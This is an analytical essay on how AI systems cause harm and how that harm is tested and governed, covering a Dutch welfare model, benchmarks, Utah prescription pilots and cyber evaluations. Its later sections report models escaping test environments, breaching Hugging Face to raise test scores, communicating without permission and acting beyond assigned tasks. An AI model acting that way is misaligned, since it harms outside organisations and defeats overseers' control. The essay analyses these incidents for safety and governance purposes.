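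Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would decide whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. Staff would also receive training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

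The city's Participation Council, a committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, still wanted it to stop. The council argued in March 2022 that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. (Smart Check looked for applications with major errors, which is a broader target than fraud.)

Amsterdam defined fairness as wrongly flagging people from different groups at similar rates. The first version of its model failed this test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

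To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. They gave less weight to serious errors by people with non-Western nationalities and more weight to errors by people with Western nationalities. This weakened any link the model had learned between errors and characteristics more common among migrants. In the next test, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates. It also appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

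In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The model flagged more applicants than expected and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The journalists found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag people with children, a group the city had not checked.

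The investigation does not establish why the bias reversed. It may have reversed because the model was trained only on people the city had already chosen to investigate but then scored ordinary applicants. Error rates that are equal across groups in one set of cases may be unequal in another, as Yang and colleagues found when they moved X-ray models between hospitals. Some of the reversal could also be due to chance, because the 1,600 applications included only a limited number of wrongly flagged people from each group.

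The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

Stopping use of the model protected applicants from a system that had failed its own test, but it also returned them to caseworkers who, according to the city's analysis, were biased against the same groups. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The Participation Council's Anke van der Vliet replied that her group had always considered the old process discriminatory too. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.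 Correcting those biases would have been the natural next step, since the city had already found evidence of them while developing the model.

The public record of the project is also misleading. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the old process and choosing cases better than staff. The pilot's results contradicted both claims. An official in another city who relied on the register might conclude that Amsterdam had dropped a successful model.

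### The strike on a school in Minab

There is much less public evidence about AI's role in a US missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US forces used Maven, an AI system from Palantir that helps choose targets.

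Much of what the public knows about the cause of the school strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a post in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration, summarises Bloomberg's findings. The Pentagon investigators reportedly blamed outdated satellite images and other flawed intelligence, staff cuts, and over-reliance on AI for work that had once taken human analysts hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) also mentions ignored warnings. The headlines of Erfan's post and of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, blame AI, but both texts describe it as one of several causes.

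Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Both could be true if the records supplied to Maven wrongly identified the building as a military site, because the software could then have worked as designed and still recommended a school.

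David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That would not rule out over-reliance, because a person can approve a target without checking the evidence for it. Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams could have worked at once, so this figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

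To judge Maven's part in the strike, outsiders would need to know what the system displayed, how old the images were, who reviewed the target and whether the reviewers received any warning. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26. Even the developer of a model inside the system may lack this information. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

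## Can tests and incident records show where a model will cause harm?

Three public databases collect reports of harmful uses of AI: the OECD's AI incident monitor, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. They rely mostly on news stories, lawsuits and regulators' announcements. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses all three to study harm to children.

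### 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao and colleagues included an event if AI played a material part, the event affected someone under 18, and the report gave enough detail to classify it. They found 1,331 incidents, 1,143 of them in the OECD's monitor. The systems ranged from chatbots and image generators to a robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus.

Two researchers classified each incident by the harm to the child, the wider harm to society, and one "primary failure mode", the failure closest to the harm.

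| Type of failure | Incidents | Share | Largest category within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment (how people set up, governed and used the system) | 779 | 59% | Breach of the norms of the setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

Jiao and colleagues cite Snap's chatbot My AI as an example of a breach of norms. Snap put it in an app with many young users, where it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Sexual depictions and sexual exploitation of children made up a third of the incidents in their whole collection. They conclude that harm to children is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical", meaning it comes from technology, people and institutions together, not from the model alone.

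### Do the counts support that conclusion?

Two cases that Jiao and colleagues describe in detail show how much an incident's category depends on the coding rule. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nude images. The researchers classified this as malicious use, but they also write that the decisive control is over what the image generator will produce. Near Baltimore, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The researchers classified this as a model failure, but they call the model's error ordinary and blame the severity on the school's response, which had no step for a person to confirm the alarm.

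Recording only the failure closest to the harm probably overstates the share caused by people and institutions, because they usually act after the model does. Even an accurate count of deployment failures would not show that improving models is a poor way to prevent the resulting harm. Snap could have kept My AI away from children, but a model that declined to discuss those topics with a 13-year-old would also have prevented the harm.

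The two researchers' agreement on failure modes was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This is below the usual standard of 0.80 for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat these findings as provisional. The two researchers disagreed most over similar categories, such as a breach of norms and a breach of regulations, which both belong to the deployment group, so the group totals may be more reliable than the counts for separate categories. But the line between deployment and misuse also looks blurred. Of the 447 incidents of sexual depiction or exploitation, 138 were classified as breaches of norms and only 100 as malicious use.

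The study also did not record whether the models involved had passed any safety tests. Its title describes something that could easily happen, but the data cannot show how often it happened.

### What incident databases leave out

Incident counts can't show how risky a system is for each child, because nobody knows how many children used it without harm. Suppose newspapers report 100 incidents with a chatbot that 100 million children use, and 10 with a talking toy that 1 million use. The toy is ten times as risky for each child, despite having fewer reported incidents. Similarly, the sharp rise in reported incidents after 2022 could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more children used it, or that journalists paid more attention.

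The databases also favour sudden, shocking events. A wrongful arrest at a school makes the news, while a teenager who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot usually does not. Most of the sources are in English, and one product can generate many entries. Jiao and colleagues want companies to be required to report incidents, with standard details such as the child's age band and whether the child was using the system. That would reduce the dependence on journalists, but calculating an incident rate would still require figures on how much the systems are used.

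Incident records are much better at revealing routes to harm that testers had not considered. The girls in Almendralejo never used the app, so no test of how it treated its users would have found the problem. In another case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversations with a persona on Character.AI, a chatbot service. Jiao and colleagues point out that a long relationship with a chatbot can do harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule, and a test that checks one message at a time would miss that harm.

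### The same answer for different users

People who test a model before release usually don't know who will act on its answers. Advice to fast for a day may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes insulin. *Safe for Whom?* describes an attempt to measure how much this matters.

The researchers wrote general questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts, and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, based on debt, isolation, chronic illness and similar problems. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a client's profile.

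Without a profile, o3 rated the answers at about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, it rated the same answers at 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For clients of medium vulnerability, the rating fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones.

A rater that reads a list of someone's troubles might rate any answer lower. The low-vulnerability profiles partly check for this, because the ratings for those profiles stayed at 5 or rose towards 6. But nobody compared o3's ratings with those of human experts, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size.

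Real users often mention something about themselves, which might lead a model to give safer advice. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to each question. They chose the facts using either professionals' rankings of what mattered most for safety or chatbot users' rankings of what they would be most likely to mention. The added facts raised the ratings for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the ratings that o3 gave without a profile.

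The two ways of choosing facts gave similar results, probably because they produced similar lists. For health questions, the two rankings shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts. Users seem to know what matters, at least when a researcher asks them, but five facts are far fewer than the 14 in the profile that o3 saw. The experiment could not test whether a model that first asked the user questions would close more of the gap, because every conversation was one question and one answer.

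### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81 per cent covered only known risks with triggers chosen in advance, 79 per cent relied mainly on pass-or-fail results, and 68 per cent used single, isolated exchanges. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their thresholds.

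Such tests can still be useful. If a model helps with a dangerous request in a test, it can probably do so elsewhere, and capability tests in cybersecurity can show whether a model can break into a network at all. A good score is harder to interpret because the makers of a benchmark turn a broad idea such as toxicity into a set of prompts, and the model's answers into a number. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

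They propose adjusting benchmark results for how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind.

On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of requests for hateful or toxic content. In WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, these two kinds of request made up 0.05 and 0.14 per cent of all requests. Multiplying these shares by the rates at which the model failed to refuse gives about 1.1 unsafe answers about self-harm and 6.9 hateful or toxic ones for every 100,000 requests of all kinds.

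The estimate changes with the deployment context. If 5 per cent of the requests to a counselling service for teenagers were about self-harm, the same model would give about 110 unsafe answers per 100,000 requests, a hundred times the earlier estimate. The formula is accurate only if real requests are as hard to handle as those in the benchmark, and it gives a mildly bad answer the same weight as a fatal one.

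Yu and colleagues took severity into account in a trial benchmark about the mental health of US teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good answer in 12.5 per cent of their responses. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59 per cent and Claude's at 3 per cent. Per conversation, their figures imply more potential harm from Claude Sonnet 5. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation, while a health department deciding where to act first needs the total.

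These estimates are rough because the researchers had to assume how often teenagers ask for such advice, and the AI model that graded the answers agreed exactly with an expert on only 77 per cent of a sample of 30.

Testing a model by itself also misses failures that arise when the parts of a system interact. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component finds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A second classifies the case as a mental health crisis, a language model writes a reply based on that classification, and the passing complaint becomes a formal report to the employer. Each component might have passed its own test, and often no single company can see all the components.

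### Starting from the place of use

An organisation that wants to use a model could start with its own concerns and then look for tests that address them. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a procedure for this. Evaluators interview the people who will use, manage or be affected by a system, and turn their worries into defined, measurable properties. They record these in a "Context Brief", along with the workflow, the incentives and the main uncertainties.

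One example is a railway operator with 1,000 employees that is considering software to rank job applicants. A manager asks whether the software will save time or create more work, which the evaluators treat as a question about productivity. They treat another concern, that staff will lose their skills, as a question about over-reliance. They then decide which evidence they can get from the software's output and which requires watching people work. For example, a ranking may influence hiring simply because busy recruiters read the applications at the top first. An accuracy test of the scores would not reveal that, but the operator could shuffle the order for some recruiters and see whether their choices changed.

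The railway example is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues do not report a case in which the procedure prevented harm. The procedure also depends on somebody raising the right concern. Amsterdam, for example, did not check how its welfare model treated people with children.

### Utah's acne pilot

Some failures appear only when real people use a system. A staged release tests for these failures at the human interaction layer, with actual patients or customers. The developer starts with a few users under close supervision and relaxes the supervision if the results are good.

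On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI can issue a first prescription for acne without a doctor's visit. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and other cases go to a clinician. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan:

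- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the next stage, which includes up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
- After that, a doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has referred to a clinician.

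To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It must also send the state monthly reports. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said it had tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

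### What 100 patients can reveal

Even if the first stage goes perfectly, the AI could still make serious errors fairly often. Suppose it makes one with probability *p* for each patient. The chance of seeing none among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 100 patients, this is about 3 per cent. The last column of the table shows how likely a pilot is to reveal a rarer problem.

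| Patients | Upper bound on the error rate if there are no serious errors | Chance of seeing at least one error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

A pilot of 100 patients would probably expose an AI that often chose the wrong treatment, but it would usually miss an error that affects one patient in 1,000. If 100,000 people later used the service, that error would affect about 100 of them. These estimates assume that reviewers recognise every serious error and that later patients resemble the first ones.

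In the first stage, the doctors can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient. The absence of adverse events would therefore be evidence about the AI and two doctors working together, and only the doctors' disagreements with the AI would reveal its own errors. Once the AI prescribes directly, adverse events become more informative about the AI, but patients have less protection.

The agreement target is also a fairly weak test with so few patients. An AI that doctors would agree with on only 90 per cent of cases in the long run would still have about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Doctors who see the AI's choice first may accept it too readily, so it would be a better test to have them choose a treatment before seeing the AI's answer.

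An older Utah pilot shows that an AI's rate of agreement with doctors depends on how agreement is defined. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan with larger stages, in which doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's renewal decisions, and that agreement rose to 97 per cent after a second doctor's review. Only the second figure would meet a 95 per cent target like Nolla's. If the second doctor looked only at disputed cases, this review could raise the figure but not lower it.

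The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since announced partnerships with outside evaluators for its clinical pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's guidance, *Regulatory Relief Process*, asks companies to publish how often doctors disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. This comparison is sensible because a 9 per cent rate of disagreement with the AI would be worrying if doctors almost always agreed with each other, but unremarkable if they disagreed just as often.

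Doctors disagree on whether such pilots should run. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending Doctronic's pilot in April 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report on the pilot's first three months, states that the state knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were still authorising every renewal at that point, so the absence of known serious incidents was weak evidence about what the AI would do without the doctors.

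Errors again become harder to detect in the last stage of the acne pilot. If the AI treated 1,000 patients in a month and made three serious errors, a random 10 per cent sample would miss all three about 73 per cent of the time. The extra reviews of side effects would catch some of them. But if the AI mistook another skin disease for acne, the patient might report no side effect.

Utah officials published a draft law in November that would define "meaningful review" more strictly. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a clinician would have to evaluate the output for the individual patient before it reached the patient. The later stages of the acne pilot would not meet that definition, because doctors check prescriptions after the AI has issued them.

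Fadul told KSL that he hopes to offer the service to patients as young as 13, and that he sees promise in using AI to treat urinary tract infections and influenza. Good results in adults with acne would be some evidence of how the AI would perform for teenagers with acne, but almost none of how it would perform for infections, because it would need different information and could make different mistakes.

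## Does capability or governance mainly determine harm?

Most of the harms described so far came from how people chose, trained or used a model. Better governance, meaning the rules, practices and oversight that shape how people build and use models, could have prevented many of them. But most of those models could do very little, so these cases are weak evidence that capability, meaning what a model can do when someone uses or instructs it well, matters much less than governance. A program that ranks patients by their future bills can't break into a hospital's computers, however carelessly the hospital uses it. By late 2026, some models could break into a well-protected test network without help. No model could do this when the dispute over capability and governance began, so the evidence has changed.

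### The phishing argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for looking beyond the model in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment.

In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many legitimate emails do. The harmful part is the attachment or the linked page, which the criminal doesn't have to show the model. The model therefore lacks the information needed to distinguish the phishing email from an ordinary office reminder. A developer could stop it from writing phishing emails only by stopping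 it from writing emails at all, which would also block a great deal of legitimate work.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message.

The essay applies the same reasoning to biological weapons and disinformation. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask a model about ordinary laboratory work, so the model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to avoid ever helping. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. The essay cites research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

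The argument depends on the attacker giving the model only a small, innocent-looking piece of the work, which fairly described most uses in 2024. A model that carries out a whole attack as an agent has to see much more of the work, including the target, so it has more information for deciding whether to refuse. The attacker can still lie, for example by claiming to have the target's permission, or split the work between several accounts.

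Developers can also give a model context that a single request does not contain. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The model still can't see an attachment it isn't given, but the system around it can supply the user's history. This defence needs both the flag and a model that responds to it.

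### Exceptions and a reply

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and attacks that trick a model. They accept that studying models makes sense when people rely on flawed legal or medical advice. Even within misuse, they make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. A model can detect these without information about the user's purpose.

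They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. It could avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. Many developers accept that restriction, but almost nobody would accept a model that refused to write emails. So the same lack of information about purpose can justify a refusal in one case and not in another, depending on how much legitimate use the refusal would block.

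Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or deployment context. He thinks deciding which takes skill, and that blanket statements that rule out either kind are unhelpful.

This is partly a disagreement about emphasis, because the 2024 essay does not call work on models useless. Its title conflates two claims. The first is that nobody can tell from the model alone how much harm it will do, which the phishing example supports well. The second is that changing the model does little to change the harm, which does not follow from the first. For example, removing hazardous biology from a model's training data makes the model less useful to an attacker in every deployment, although how much harm this prevents depends on what else the attacker can get.

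### Marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend judging a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond existing models and non-AI tools. Suppose fraudsters in a city cheat 1,000 people a year by writing their own emails, and 1,050 once they have a language model. The marginal harm is 50 victims a year. If email scanners improve at the same time and the number stays at 1,000, measuring the marginal harm also requires estimating how many victims there would have been with the better scanners and no model.

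With a larger group of researchers, they had applied this test to open models. They found a low marginal risk from automated detection of software vulnerabilities and a substantial one from sexual images made without consent. Those findings describe the models available in early 2024. The test still applies, but the cybersecurity risk needs to be reassessed whenever models improve.

The test can miss cumulative harm because its baseline moves with each release. If five successive releases each increase successful attacks by 10 per cent, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet attacks end up 61 per cent higher (1.1⁵ = 1.61). A government that wants to know the total effect also needs a fixed baseline, such as the number of attacks before the first release.

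### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers have assessed dangerous machines in the settings where they are used for decades, and some have tried to combine that work with the testing of AI models. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call safety assessed in a context of use "downstream" and AI developers' work on a model's general capabilities "upstream".

A downstream analysis starts with a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers a drug at the wrong rate. Engineers work back to the faults that could cause it, such as a sticking valve, and add controls until the risk is acceptable. They present the result in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The same humanoid robot would therefore need different safety cases in a care home and a factory.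 In a care home, where it touches frail people who may move unpredictably, the main controls would include a limit on its force. In a factory, the people most at risk would probably be maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

Upstream assessors instead examine whether a model can do something dangerous in any setting, such as automate a cyberattack, and what the developer should do once it can. The standards of evidence differ greatly. Downstream engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while attackers have got past the safeguards of language models in tens of per cent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that those models are unacceptable, because the significance of a failure rate depends on how the model is used. A success rate that is a nuisance when attackers make a recipe app swear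 would be intolerable against a model that controls a chemical plant.

They suggest that upstream tests could supply a list of general ways models go wrong, and downstream engineers could then work out what each would mean in a particular place. If the list included distribution shift, engineers working on a self-driving car would ask whether road signs in France and Germany differ in meaning or size, and whether any difference could put the car on a dangerous path.

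Using one AI model to guard another can also fail if both make the same mistakes, which engineers call a common mode failure. Suppose a model and a separate monitor each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of dangerous requests get past both. If they learned from the same data and miss the same requests, 10 per cent get past both, so the monitor adds no protection.

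McDermid and colleagues sketch a combined safety case with linked arguments about ethics, the whole system, any model built for a specific purpose and any general-purpose model underneath. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) takes the same whole-system approach to both narrow and frontier models. A combined case would require the developer and deployer to show how their evidence fits together, which neither has to do when the model test and workplace assessment are separate. But McDermid and colleagues describe most of the links as research still to be done, and a diagram of the arguments cannot establish how much good oversight compensates for a more dangerous model.

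### The Zero Energy test

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to give early warning if AI became able to automate a complex cyberattack from start to finish. They thought outside organisations should lead this work because a developer has little reason to build the best possible attack with its own model. The UK's AI Security Institute has since given almost exactly this kind of warning.

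In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no weak route left in it for a model to find.

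The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while an older one never did.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is enough to conclude that it would succeed at least about 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Nobody helped any of the models during a run, and the network stayed the same while the model changed. The results are therefore good evidence that capability alone can turn a harmless attempt into a successful attack.

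The test conditions limit what the result implies about real companies. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards that the public versions of the models have. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours, so a team that noticed the intrusion in the first hour could have cut it off. The test therefore measured what the model can do when governance is almost absent.

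Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations on a wider set of tests, involving attacks against real software and hardware, and reports a large but less abrupt improvement. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

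When an attack has many steps, a moderate improvement in a model's reliability at each step can sharply increase its chance of completing the attack. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that completes each step 80 per cent of the time will finish about one attack in 87, and one that completes each step 99 per cent of the time will finish about four in five. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can often retry a failed step. But a model just short of the necessary reliability does hardly any harm of this kind, so several years with few recorded incidents would be poor evidence about the next model.

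### Harm during development

The Zero Energy network was a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a different cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models obtained information there that helped them score higher on the test. The breach was serious, though its immediate consequences were limited.

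Around 1,200 agents, each a separate copy of a model working on a task, had been communicating without permission, and about 700 took part in the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that 95 per cent of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, so no customer had misused it and no hospital or school had put it in the wrong workflow. A staged release like the one for Utah's acne service would not have prevented the harm, which happened before any release.

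Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the systems of real organisations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information. It disclosed a fourth case in September, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. The AI Security Institute also had an incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

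| | OpenAI | Anthropic (first three cases) | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly one unreleased model | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Claude Mythos 5 |
| How they reached the internet | Got out of a restricted environment | A misunderstanding with a testing partner left access on | The institute gave them access on purpose |
| Cyber safeguards | Off for the test | Off for the test | Off for the test |

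The bottom row comes from Willison's *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers have good reason to switch safeguards off, because otherwise they would measure the safeguards and not the model. But this means the most capable models sometimes run with the fewest restrictions inside the companies that make them, where the developer is also the deployer.

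### Capability, alignment or governance?

Observers drew different conclusions from the OpenAI incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, told Booth that it was a wake-up call about losing control of powerful AI. He asked what people should expect of much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, blamed poor practice. She said that the environment was not truly sealed off, and that operators of nuclear plants often disconnect dangerous systems from the internet entirely.

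OpenAI also missed warnings. Jackson and Ford report that one of its teams saw agents using unapproved communication and internet access in late May, and another found more evidence on June 27. A fault in the agents' message board triggered a security incident on July 5. The attack on Hugging Face came on July 11, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening.

Others see a failure of alignment, because the models did things that the people testing them did not want. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses misalignment in training and testing, difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way to stop, and gaps in the safeguards on internal tests. Anthropic blames its incidents on a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

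All three explanations can be right about the OpenAI incident. A much weaker model could not have got out, a better-aligned one would not have tried, and a properly isolated one would have had no route out. Removing any one of these causes would probably have prevented the attack, so someone who calls one of them the real cause is mostly saying which they think is easiest to fix.

The relative importance of capability and governance differs between incidents. Anthropic's testers had wrongly told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. They exploited common security weaknesses, not newly discovered flaws. The testers' false information points mainly to governance. The AI Security Institute had planned to give its model internet access, so the problem was how the model behaved and was supervised, not how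 it was contained. The case for capability is clearest at OpenAI, where the models overcame a barrier meant to contain them.

These diagnoses are provisional. According to Jackson and Ford, three outside researchers had six days to examine the OpenAI incident and relied heavily on one of the OpenAI models involved to read the records. The researchers had no access to the unreleased model. OpenAI also limited their review to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the warnings in May.

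It is also unclear whether newer models are more likely to stay within their instructions. OpenAI built a test, based on the incident, of whether a model goes beyond its assigned task when that task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results of 48.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the opposite trend in scenarios simulated entirely by language models, where GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

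Both results may be accurate, because the two tests use different situations. A developer that has just had an embarrassing incident will work hardest on preventing that kind of behaviour, so its test will show more improvement than tests of other situations. The institute's result is a reason not to assume that alignment improves along with capability.

### Bottlenecks and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed some of their views since 2024. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected its largest effects to take decades. They also expected people and organisations to stay in control, and argued that this would not require technical breakthroughs.

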